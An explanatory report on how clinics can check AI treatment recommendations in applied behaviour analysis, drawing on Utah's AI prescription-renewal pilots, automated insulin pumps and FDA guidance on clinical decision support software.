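# Safeguards against harm when AI recommendations inform treatment decisions

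## How a model's output becomes a change in treatment

Clinicians in several fields now use *recommenders*, software models that suggest a treatment, a dose, a goal or a change to a programme for one person. A recommender might suggest which drug to try, how many hours of therapy to prescribe, which skill to teach or when to give up on a plan. Its output reaches the patient only when somebody acts on it. Usually a clinician accepts the suggestion and a second person carries it out. Both mistakes and safeguards can be introduced at any point in this process.

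The route from a model's output to a change in treatment is easy to follow in applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that many specialists regard as the gold standard for autistic children. ABA changes behaviour by altering what comes before and after it, and practitioners guide the work by measuring each client repeatedly. The Council of Autism Service Providers, whose members run ABA services, says in its *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis* that practitioners have adopted AI faster than laws and guidelines can keep up. Celiberti and Sasikumar, who reviewed that guidance, write that agencies already use AI for tasks including clinical programming, public relations and staff training.

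### One programme and the people who run it

According to *A Gamified Framework to Assist Therapists with the ABA Therapy for Autism* (2024), ABA starts with an evaluation of the person's strengths, difficulties and the behaviours that need attention, after which clinicians tailor the treatment and collect data throughout. Treatment is organised into *programmes*, each a written procedure for teaching one skill or reducing one behaviour.

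Suppose a four-year-old boy can't say what he wants and pulls adults to the fridge by the sleeve. His programme might set the target that he hands over a picture of juice within five seconds of seeing a carton out of reach. The technician first prompts him by guiding his hand to the picture, later only points at it, and eventually just waits, since the aim is for him to need no prompts. When he hands over the picture, he immediately gets a sip of juice as a reward. He gets ten tries in a session, and the technician marks each one as correct without help, correct with help, or wrong. The programme also sets a criterion for mastery, such as eight out of ten correct without help in three sessions in a row, with two different adults. Once he meets it, he moves on to something harder, such as choosing between a picture of juice and a picture of a shoe.

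The *behaviour analyst*, a certified clinician (in the United States usually a Board Certified Behavior Analyst, or BCBA), designs the treatment programme, is responsible for it and decides when to change it. The *technician* delivers the sessions under the analyst's supervision. Under one insurer's policy, which the *Practice Parameters* quote, technicians mostly collect the data and behaviour analysts regularly analyse them. The analyst usually reads the data as a graph of one child's behaviour over time, and may then change the prompt, reward, criterion or target, or drop the programme.

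Programmes for reducing a behaviour have the same parts, plus an account of what the behaviour gets for the child. A boy may bang his head to get attention or to get out of a task, and a response that suits one reason can reinforce the behaviour if he is doing it for the other. A bad change to a head-banging programme can lead to injury the same afternoon, while a bad change to the juice programme delays his progress by some weeks.

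*Machine learning-based ABA treatment recommendation and personalization for autism spectrum disorder* (Kohli, Kar and colleagues, 2022) describes how therapists choose from a very large range of possible skills to teach, considering the child's age, level of functioning and deficits, as well as the family's needs and available time. Much of the choice depends on the therapist's experience and subjective preference, and qualified clinicians are scarce. These two problems make up most of the case for using a recommender.

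### What kinds of software make the suggestions

Some recommenders don't use machine learning. Somebody writes a rule, such as suggesting a revision to the plan after ten sessions without a fall in tantrums, and the software applies it to every client. The *Practice Parameters* give a similar example of clinical decision support, a system that suggests other interventions when a patient's tantrums are not decreasing. A behaviour analyst can read such a rule and see exactly why it produced a suggestion and what it leaves out, such as a client's ear infection the week before.

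A model trained on labelled records relies on patterns in past cases instead of a written rule. Each label records an outcome or a clinician's decision, and the model estimates the most likely label for a new case. Botelho, at the University of São Paulo, trained such models on ABA therapy data to support the management of children's individual education plans. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, the models reached 0.85 for the label "Validated" and about 0.80 for "Completed". They did poorly on "Rejected", which had few examples, yet a summary measure weighted across all the labels was roughly 0.90. That kind of weighting favours common cases, so a high score can hide poor performance on rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones. Labels also reflect the habits of the people who made them. If a clinic has always prescribed too few hours,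 a model that predicts its prescriptions perfectly will also recommend too few.

A recommender can also look for similar clients and suggest what they received. Kohli and colleagues tried this with 29 autistic children aged two to six, whose parents delivered the therapy at home with online guidance from therapists. Their software turned each child into a list of numbers: age, gender, and scores from two standard assessments, one of social behaviour and one of language and learning skills. It then compared every pair of children by cosine similarity,

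similarity(P₁, P₂) = (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ ‖P₂‖),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. Size drops out of the formula, so a child whose every number was half of another's would count as a perfect match. In the design that Kohli and colleagues propose, the clinician sees the treatment records of the three most similar children and picks from them. Their second method, collaborative filtering, is the one that online shops use. It lays the children out against the skills in a large grid and estimates, from the filled cells, which empty cells ought to be full.

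On average, the plans of the three nearest children overlapped with the child's actual plan by about 84% for specific targets and 83% for broader skill areas. The text gives the minimum overlap for any child as 65%, but the child-by-child results include one at 55.5% for skill areas and another at 58.3% for targets. A more important limitation is that the therapist's own plan was treated as the right answer, so the overlap measures only how closely the software reproduced these therapists' choices. Where the two differed, either could have been the better choice. Kohli and colleagues raise this problem in their review of earlier systems, which were meant to improve patients' outcomes but which researchers scored on matching a prescription. In their own study, they also counted how many of the recommended targets the children went on to master.

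Reinforcement learning treats therapy as a series of choices and looks for those that earn the most reward over time. In *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics* (2023), the software suggests which topic the therapist should open or continue in the next turn of the conversation. The reward is an inferred score for the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient, used in place of the eventual outcome. *SupervisorBot* (2022) presents the same idea as a live aid during sessions and proposes extending it to finer suggestions, such as a belief for the patient to examine. The quality of the suggestions depends on how well the score tracks the outcome. A topic that keeps a patient comfortable might raise the alliance score without improving the problem, and in applied behaviour analysis, a reward for each mastered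 target would favour easy targets. Kohli and colleagues warn that, without a supervisor's oversight, treatment recommenders in general may prescribe medicines very different from those clinicians would choose, at unacceptable risk.

Language models can draft a goal, a session note or a whole treatment plan for a behaviour analyst in seconds. Their characteristic failure is what the *Practice Parameters* call confabulation, in which the model fills a gap with something plausible but false. The guidance gives the example of a tool that completes a half-written goal with the wrong target skill. Research on these models in autism care is thin. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature up to February 2025 and found ten eligible studies among 553 records. Recurring problems included small samples, limited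 validation and hallucinations. One of the ten studies compared answers from physicians and language models to 239 online questions about autism. Evaluators preferred the physicians' answers 47% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and found the physicians more accurate, but they ranked ChatGPT highest for empathy. The models tested are now several generations old, so the ranking may not hold, but a warm, fluent answer is still poor evidence of accuracy.

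### From the session to the screen and back to the child

A recommendation about the boy's juice programme starts with what the technician records. *AI-Augmented Behavior Analysis for Children with Developmental Disabilities* (2021) points out that direct observation takes time and leaves room for human error. Heavy caseloads add to the strain. If the technician points at the picture without noticing, she will record that the boy acted without help, and he will seem to have mastered a skill that he has only with her. Badly designed forms also make records inaccurate. In *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026), practitioners who tried a story-writing tool found its 0-to-100 behaviour score hard to apply because a behaviour is "often all or nothing", and they asked for yes-or-no questions tied to a goal. Staff who must enter a more precise score than they can observe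 will guess, and the software will process the guess as a measurement.

Next the model uses the data to make a suggestion, in this case that the boy move on to two pictures. This is a *wrong recommendation*, one that a competent clinician with full information about the client would not follow. Bad data caused this one, but a model can also make a wrong recommendation from clean data if it has no data on comparable children or if its reward favors the wrong outcome.

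Software can also cause harm by failing to make a suggestion. Suppose a boy has made no progress for a month because he no longer cares for the juice he gets as a reward, and the software doesn't suggest a change. Collaborative filtering is prone to such omissions. Kohli and colleagues note that these methods often count an empty cell as mildly negative, so a skill that nobody has taught to similar children is less likely to be recommended, whether or not this child needs it. A missing suggestion is harder to catch than a bad one because the clinician has nothing to examine, and she will find the problem only if she looks at the boy's data for some other reason.

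The display affects how much of a model's output a clinician sees and uses. Kohli and colleagues observe that a clinician who receives a list of 100 goals will probably consider only the first 5, 10 or 20, so a good suggestion ranked fortieth is likely to be overlooked. In the trial of the story-writing tool, the AI recommendations received a favourable average rating of 4.42, but some practitioners did not know how to use them. Frontline staff wanted short summaries of each student and thought the system-wide charts were more useful to supervisors. The *Practice Parameters* advise showing an output alongside related data such as trends and note summaries. A recommendation such as "Move to two pictures" is easy to accept when it appears alone. If the display also shows the last ten sessions and the name of the technician who ran them, the behaviour analyst might notice that only one adult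 ever got the result.

The analyst then decides whether to follow the recommendation. She may accept a wrong one, perhaps through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Or she may reject a right one because the last few were poor or because it contradicts a plan she prefers. Rejecting a right recommendation attracts less attention because the boy's treatment doesn't change, but it still harms him if his present programme is failing. AIC-ABA's *Artificial Intelligence and Behavior Analysis* (2025), guidelines from a consortium of behaviour analysts and AI specialists, makes the analyst answerable for every output she uses and treats a drafted goal as a starting point for her to revise. But the *Practice Parameters* mention designs in which the software's report goes to the patient with no human review.

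A sound decision can still fail if staff carry it out inconsistently. Suppose the behaviour analyst correctly asks for a new reward, but one technician offers it after every correct try while another hands it over whenever the boy fusses. His responses to this inconsistency go into the next batch of data and will make the change look useless. The recommender receives the technicians' marks but no record of how they gave the reward, so it may then suggest abandoning a good plan.

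### Why errors in ABA surface late

Most ABA errors have no equivalent of the blood test that may reveal a wrong drug dose within days. Behaviour varies from day to day with sleep, illness and who is in the room, so a few poor sessions prove little, and the mastery criterion itself spans several sessions. Some sound plans also look bad at first, because a behaviour that stops earning its usual reward often gets worse before it fades. An analyst who knows this may wait while a mistaken plan does harm. Progress is slow for many children, and nobody can see how fast the same child would have learned under a different programme. In the trial by Kohli and colleagues, the detailed assessments took place at the start, at month four and at month six. A badly chosen goal that escaped notice in the weekly consultations could have run for months before the next full assessment, in children at an age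 when early teaching matters most.

Many clients cannot report the error either. *SupervisorBot* notes that a psychotherapy patient can give feedback directly to the therapist, who may then put less weight on the software's suggestions. But a child in ABA may be two years old or have no speech, and the programme may be meant to teach him to ask for things. He can still protest by crying or pushing the cards away, but a technician may record the crying as another behaviour to reduce rather than as a complaint. Parents and technicians therefore have to notice the error for him.

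### An invented clinic

In an imaginary clinic, a recommender makes 1,000 programme-change recommendations a month. Sixty are wrong, and 10 of those could cause serious harm, for example by changing how staff respond when a child bangs his head. The other 50, like the premature move to two pictures, waste a child's time and perhaps try his patience. Over 20 working days, this averages 50 recommendations a day, three of them wrong, with a potentially serious error every two days.

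The 60 wrong recommendations are an assumption, not a finding from Kohli and colleagues. In their results, the 16% or so of targets outside the overlap were disagreements with a therapist, and nobody established how many were errors. The assumption is also fairly generous to the software, since a behaviour analyst who accepted every recommendation would be right 94 times in 100 and could work for days without seeing a reason to stop. The 60 also leaves out children who needed a change when the software suggested none, and any harm that results when an analyst turns down one of the 940 right recommendations or a technician delivers it badly.

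## Deciding what the system may recommend and how closely each recommendation is checked

A behaviour analyst who spent ten minutes checking each of the hypothetical clinic's 1,000 monthly recommendations would need about 167 hours a month, which is a full-time job. Most need less than ten minutes, and a few need much more. The clinic therefore has to decide in advance which recommendations to check closely, which to check briefly, and which the software may not make at all.

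### What counts as high stakes

In version 2.0 of its guidelines, from December 2025, AIC-ABA divides uses of AI into high-stakes and low-stakes. High-stakes uses have "significant, often irreversible implications" for health, safety or well-being, and they include anything that directly affects people's rights, livelihoods or access to essential services. Low-stakes uses, such as spell-checking, autocomplete and formatting, mostly assist, have reversible outcomes and would do minimal harm if they went wrong. For high-stakes uses, AIC-ABA asks for informed consent, more frequent evaluation and, whenever possible, closed systems that keep client data inside the organisation. It also suggests that an ethics committee could approve high-stakes uses.

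Ordinary teaching decisions are hard to classify by stakes. AIC-ABA lists treatment recommendations among its high-stakes examples without qualification, which puts a suggestion that a boy move from one picture to two in the same class as a new plan for head-banging. Yet the analyst can remove the second picture the next day, and a reversible outcome is supposed to indicate low stakes. Most of what an ABA recommender produces fits both descriptions in this way, and AIC-ABA's guidelines don't cover specific protocols.

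A clinic can avoid this problem by labeling the whole tool high-stakes and sorting its individual recommendations by how much harm they could do. Whatever the tool's legal risk class, families still consent to it as a high-stakes system and the clinic still evaluates it often. The analyst concentrates on the recommendations that could do the most harm.

### Sorting the recommendations

Utah has a state agency that supervises trials of clinical AI, and it already sorts proposals in roughly this way. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office grows more reluctant to test a use as the possible damage from an error becomes more serious or more lasting. ABA needs two further questions, because its errors surface late and many of its clients can't complain. For each type of recommendation, a clinic would ask:

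1. What is the worst that could plausibly happen if the recommendation is wrong and staff follow it?
2. Could the clinic undo the harm, and at what cost to the child?
3. How long would it take somebody to notice, given how often anyone looks at the data?
4. Can the child refuse, and would staff recognise the refusal?

If the answer to the first question is serious harm, the recommendation needs full review regardless of the other answers. If the clinic added up points for each answer instead, a change to a head-banging plan might avoid full review because an error could show the same afternoon, which would lower its score. Where the worst harm is modest, a bad answer to any of the other questions should move the recommendation up a level. A senior clinician would assign these levels before the software goes live. Any analyst could then move a recommendation up for a particular child, such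 as a boy who runs towards traffic, but not down.

| Recommendation | Worst plausible harm | Undoing it | When an error would show | Child's means of refusing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch between two rewards the analyst has approved | A dull session | Switch back | Same session | Ignores the reward | Automatic, with later sampling |
| Move from one picture to two | Some weeks of lost progress | Return to one picture | A few sessions | Pushes the cards away | Analyst approves first |
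| Cut therapy from 25 hours a week to 15 | Months of lost teaching at an early age | Hard once the hours have gone to another child | Months | None, though parents can refuse | Full review with the family |
| Change how staff respond to head-banging | Head injury | May be impossible | Same afternoon, or weeks if the rise is gradual | Protest may look like the behaviour itself | Full review by two clinicians |

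Advancing a mastered target usually belongs in the second row, but this depends on the skill. If a boy has learned to stop at a kerb when an adult calls, the next step might be to practise with the adult further away, and he could be killed if he isn't ready. A clinic therefore has to sort recommendations by what the child will be doing, rather than file every "next step" under one heading.

A cut in weekly therapy hours can be hard to reverse, even though it causes no immediate injury and the clinic can in principle restore the hours. The technician's free afternoons go to another family, and an insurer may take the lower figure as evidence of what the child needs. The loss may go unnoticed until the next full assessment, whereas the family will notice a mistaken increase in hours within a week. AIC-ABA's definition covers cuts like this because therapy hours are a form of access to care.

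Even a small change to a treatment plan for self-injury can be dangerous. For example, waiting ten seconds before responding when a child bangs his head changes what he gets from doing it. The software may have no record of why he does it or of a recent toothache. The analyst needs to consult the assessment behind the existing plan, and a second clinician should read the change before any technician tries it.

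### Limits that act before a clinician sees anything

Review depends on the reviewer's attention, which can lapse when they are tired. A limit written into the software applies to every case, but it covers only the hazards that someone anticipated.

The simplest limit is to exclude certain procedures altogether. An ABA recommender should not propose starting or intensifying physical restraint, punishment or a feeding programme. Restraint can injure or kill a child, and punishment can frighten him and teach him to avoid the adults who use it. A child who refuses food may have pain or trouble swallowing, and pressing him to eat could make him choke. Before using any of these procedures, a competent clinician would want a medical opinion, specific consent or an in-person observation of the child, and the software has none of these. It can still alert the analyst that staff are restraining a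 child more often than last month.

A filter for forbidden words won't enforce the exclusion, because a language model could describe restraint as "hold his hands gently until he is calm". A list of what the software *may* recommend is safer, because it leaves out anything unforeseen. The first clinical AI pilot that Utah authorised uses such a list. It allows a system made by a company called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts renewals to an attached list of 192 drugs. An ABA clinic could write a similar list of permitted changes, such as the next prompt level, another approved reward or a longer gap between practice sessions.

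Caps limit the size of a change. A clinic might let the software suggest cutting a child's hours by no more than 10% at a time. Five such cuts in a row would take a child from 30 hours a week to under 18, so the cap also has to cover the total change over several months. Many ABA changes, such as whether staff respond to a tantrum, have no natural size, and a partial change may be worse than none if it teaches the child that longer tantrums work. For those, a sensible cap is one change per programme at a time, so that the analyst can tell which change had which effect.

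Minimum-data rules stop the software from suggesting anything until it has enough data. For the juice programme, the rule might require five sessions since the last change, results from two adults and a record of the prompt used on every try. The second adult's results matter most because, if one technician points at the picture without noticing, the boy's scores with somebody else will probably be lower. An alert about a dangerous rise in self-injury should bypass the rule and go straight to the analyst, because the child could be injured before a fifth session takes place.

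Doctronic's minimum requirements include a photograph of the patient's current prescription label and a search for a more recent prescription. If the search finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) later considered whether the pilot should also require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a clinician who renews with little information may still know the patient, whereas the software never does.

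### Withholding a suggestion when the model is unsure

A model can also abstain, which means that it produces no suggestion when its own estimate of being right is too low. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = suggestions shown ÷ all cases

error among answered cases = wrong suggestions shown ÷ suggestions shown

Suppose a clinic's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month and gives each one a confidence score, and the clinic withholds those with the lowest scores.

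| Suggestions shown | Coverage | Wrong ones shown | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 60 | 6% |
| 800 | 80% | 24 | 3% |
| 500 | 50% | 10 | 2% |

Withholding the first 200 suggestions removes 36 wrong ones and halves the error rate. If another 300 are withheld, the analyst avoids only 14 more wrong suggestions and loses 286 correct ones. She then has to work out those cases from scratch or leave the children on programmes that have stopped helping them.

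The table also hides which errors remain. Perhaps 8 of the 10 potentially serious errors are among the 24 that survive the first cut. This is quite possible, because a model tends to be surest when the data look clean, and the data look very clean when a technician has failed to record her prompts. The confidence threshold therefore has to vary with the stakes. Let p be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, H the harm if staff follow a wrong one, and c the cost of leaving the analyst without a suggestion. In the simplest version, the software should show the suggestion only when

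p × H < c, or p < c/H.

If a wrong teaching step does 20 times as much harm as a withheld suggestion, the software can show suggestions with up to a 5% chance of error. If a wrong change to a self-injury plan is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit falls to 0.1%. A clinic would need about 3,000 comparable cases in a row without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is that low. Few clinics will ever see that many, so every self-injury recommendation should get a full review, even if its confidence score is high.

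Abstention disadvantages some clients more than others. A model trained mostly on children who speak will be less sure about children who don't, and may withhold suggestions for exactly the children whose programmes most need attention. Its overall error rate would still look low. A clinic should therefore work out coverage (how often the system makes a suggestion) separately for each group of clients. It should also make sure the system shows when and why it has abstained. An analyst who sees "No suggestion: only two sessions since the last change" knows to look for herself, whereas she may take a blank screen to mean that all is well.

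### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Some medical systems already act without anyone reviewing each decision. The best established is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to raise, lower or stop the flow of insulin from a pump, making up to 288 adjustments a day. A clinician helps choose the settings and reviews the records later, and the user can take back control at any time.

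Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Severity alone would justify full review of every adjustment an automated insulin pump makes, but that would make the device useless. The risk is tolerable without full review because each adjustment is small and the next glucose reading arrives within minutes. The software limits how much insulin the pump can add automatically, and it reduces or suspends delivery when it predicts that glucose will fall too low. If the sensor signal drops out, the system typically sounds an alert and returns to a preset rate. Most systems rely on the user to announce meals, because food raises glucose faster than the insulin can act.

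With these limits in place, the clinic has to judge severity by the worst harm that one decision can do within them before something corrects it. Insulin already under the skin will still keep working for hours, and no software can remove it. The protection also depends on accurate measurement, because a sensor that reads too high can cause the algorithm to make errors many times in a row.

### Utah's prescription renewals

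Doctronic's pilot went live in January 2026 under an agreement that runs from October 2025. The patient proves who they are, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose, and the agreement excludes controlled substances. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician.

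The agreement sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next, and that reviewers score the risk of every disagreement.

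The state has since tightened the first step. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The change makes sense because 250 prescriptions spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 each, and a run of easy renewals for allergy tablets would have let the pilot advance for heart drugs that physicians had barely checked. The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

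As a real example of coverage, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to physicians. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations, and physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, then, physicians disputed six or seven of the 72 renewal recommendations and thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overly cautious.

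When the first physician did not support renewal, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. This method slightly inflates the figure, because the second physician saw only the disputed renewals and could only raise it. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. This is reassuring evidence about the system's reasoning, but the physicians judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the system and both reviewers could agree and all be wrong.

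Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which could reduce needless referrals like those nine. Tuning would raise coverage, but the 91% would no longer apply, because physicians measured it at the old threshold. The extra renewals would come from cases that the system now classes as doubtful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy insists that a company should gain nothing by escalating less, yet its agreement lists the share of eligible requests approved as one of the pilot's benchmarks. The document also lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark for it.

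The state set firmer agreement requirements for a second pilot. Legion Health's system can renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Patients with signs of suicidality, mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy go straight to a clinician. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would have been well below both thresholds.

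A third company, Nolla Health, may now start patients on acne treatments, which goes beyond renewing what a physician chose. To compensate, the state placed tighter limits on the rest of the pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a list of eight creams and gels, with prescriptions reviewed before issue for the first 100 patients, weekly after issue for the next 400, and then through monthly checks of at least 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. It requires at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (the conditions that must halt the system) before physicians can switch to reviewing prescriptions after issue, and a severe adverse event returns the whole pilot to full review. The lower agreement rate is defensible because the wrong acne cream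 usually causes redness or peeling.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension and complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Perrone (2026) notes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state continued the pilot but set up a working group with the board, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews.

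The safety record is still short. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic rated the recorded disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) found that a physician still had to approve every renewal. Everything published about the system's safety comes from the period when physicians were checking all of its work, even though news reports often call it autonomous.

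### What carries over to behavioural treatment

Utah's staging and its decision to advance each group of drugs separately both suit ABA well. If analysts at a clinic approved 250 of the software's prompt changes in a row, the clinic could justify reviewing prompt changes more quickly, but it would have no evidence about the software's recommendations on self-injury. Utah's list of permitted actions, its hard stops and its return to full review after a serious event can also be used in ABA.

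Agreement rates are harder to apply to ABA. Renewing a prescription is nearly a yes-or-no decision, guided by published standards, and it doesn't change the existing treatment. An ABA recommender proposes changes, and two good analysts may choose different ones for the same child. A 98% pass mark might therefore be impossible for any software to meet, or the maker might meet it by having the software answer only the easy cases. Utah's patients can also report a side effect and ask for a doctor, which many ABA clients can't do.

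ABA lacks the insulin pump's main protection, a sensor that reports every five minutes whether the last change helped. ABA measurements may take weeks to show a trend. Checking recommendations afterwards, as in Utah's second phase, limits how long a mistake lasts but doesn't prevent the first harm. That is acceptable if the mistake is choosing a dull reward, but not if it could lead to a head injury.

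Some automatic action in ABA is still reasonable, because technicians already follow written rules without ringing the analyst each time. A programme may tell them to stop guiding the boy's hand after three correct tries and to resume after two mistakes. Software could apply the same rule. The analyst would choose the steps and the stopping point beforehand, check the results every week, and approve any step that the programme doesn't already contain.

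## Finding out what laws, payers and professional codes require

Once a clinic has decided how closely to check each kind of recommendation, it has to find out whether its plan is legal, whether insurers will pay for work done with the software's help, and whether its behaviour analysts could lose their certification. Almost every document on the subject tells clinicians to review the software's output, but the penalty for not doing so ranges from nothing to a fine of millions of euros.

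How binding a document is depends on who issued it. Statutes and regulations bind the people they name. An agency's guidance explains how the agency reads a statute, and a company may depart from that guidance if it can satisfy the statute another way. An insurer's policy binds clinics that have signed a contract with the insurer, and a professional code binds people certified in that profession. Guidelines from trade associations or volunteer groups are advice.

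### Which recommenders count as medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Manufacturers may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, so clinics can use exempt products that the FDA hasn't examined. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced the 2022 guidance.

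The statute binds software makers, while the guidance binds nobody. Neither tells a behaviour analyst how to review a recommendation, but together they influence how much the maker will show her. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
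2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

A recommender that works from a technician's marks probably meets the two conditions about data. The FDA uses "pattern" for repeated measurements from a sensor or similar system, which doesn't include marks a technician enters on a tablet. If a wristband counted a boy's head-bangs instead, the software might become a device. So might software that counted them from video, because the FDA treats any picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. The agency accepts that there is a continuum,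 and exempts a tool that uses a lung patient's average number of steps per day but not one that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. In ABA, replacing the technician's marks with sensor data might therefore remove some recording errors but also bring the software under regulation.

The recommendation must also go to a health care professional. The FDA's definition covers anyone whom a state, territory "or other governing body" has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Its examples include psychologists and speech-language pathologists but not behaviour analysts, though the list ends with any other practitioner or allied health professional. A behaviour analyst with a state licence almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear whether an analyst with only a private board's certificate does, and even less clear whether a technician does. Parents don't qualify,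 so if the software that Kohli and colleagues designed for clinicians sent its recommendations to parents' phones instead, it would be a device. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

The FDA also considers the form of the recommendation. It exempts software that offers a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not software that issues a specific treatment directive. Since January, its policy has been not to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a tool that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. The clinician then reviews, revises and finalises the plan.

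A drafted ABA plan looks much like that example. A bare "Move to two pictures" is harder to fit within the allowance, which assumes that only one option is appropriate, because good analysts could choose several different next steps for the same boy. A maker can list three possible steps instead, which may satisfy the FDA but gives no more protection to an analyst who always takes the top one.

### Seeing the basis for a recommendation

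The condition about independent review comes closest to a legal standard for checking a recommendation. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by identifying the intended users and patients, the data the software needs and the quality those data should have. Makers should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the test data for clinicians to judge whether the data resemble their own patients. Each recommendation should come with the relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected. The FDA recommends providing this information even for complex and proprietary software.

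Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a tool counts as a device can depend on what it discloses to its users. Both tools rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in patients with a similar diagnosis and demographics. The first ranks chemotherapy drugs and is exempt because the oncologist can open the full study reports, read a summary of each study's strength, see which studies match the patient most closely and check the warnings on the drug labels. The second ranks treatments for depression and is a device because its users don't get the full reports, the closest matches or the warnings. The FDA doesn't suggest that the depression tool ranks treatments less accurately.

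A large dataset doesn't make up for missing explanations. In another example, a maker trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is still a device because the clinician can't tell which information from the record it used, whether the maker tested it on separate cases, or which variables influenced the result.

Kohli and colleagues' similar-children method would meet this condition fairly well, because the analyst could judge for herself whether those children resembled her client. The maker would also have to tell her that nobody in the trial was older than six. If her client were ten, she would then know that the software had no data on children his age.

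Language models are more difficult. A model can generate a fluent reason for any goal it drafts, but that reason may have little to do with how it arrived at the goal. The maker could instead link each goal to the assessment results and sessions that support it, which the analyst can check without knowing how the model works. For the juice programme, the screen might show that the technician left the prompt blank on 11 of the 30 tries used for the recommendation. Similarly, the software in the FDA's lung patient example points out days with no step count.

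Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the FDA assumes that a clinician in a hurry won't have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. This is a problem for the self-injury alerts that an ABA clinic ought to want. The FDA's examples of devices include an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis. A weekly notice that head-banging has been rising is less urgent, but an alarm telling staff to act immediately might count as a device, so a clinic should ask the maker about its status before relying on it.

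The condition is a seriously limited safeguard because it concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. An exempt product can display its evidence clearly to a user who approves every recommendation without opening that evidence. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but these would mostly show whether clinicians can find and understand the basis for a recommendation, not whether they look for it when they have many recommendations to review and little time.

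Congress let the Secretary of Health and Human Services withdraw the exemption from a type of software, after notice and a period for comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. While the exemption stands, a clinic using such software has to examine the evidence itself. It should ask the vendor in writing whether the product is a device and, if not, how it meets each of the four conditions for exemption.

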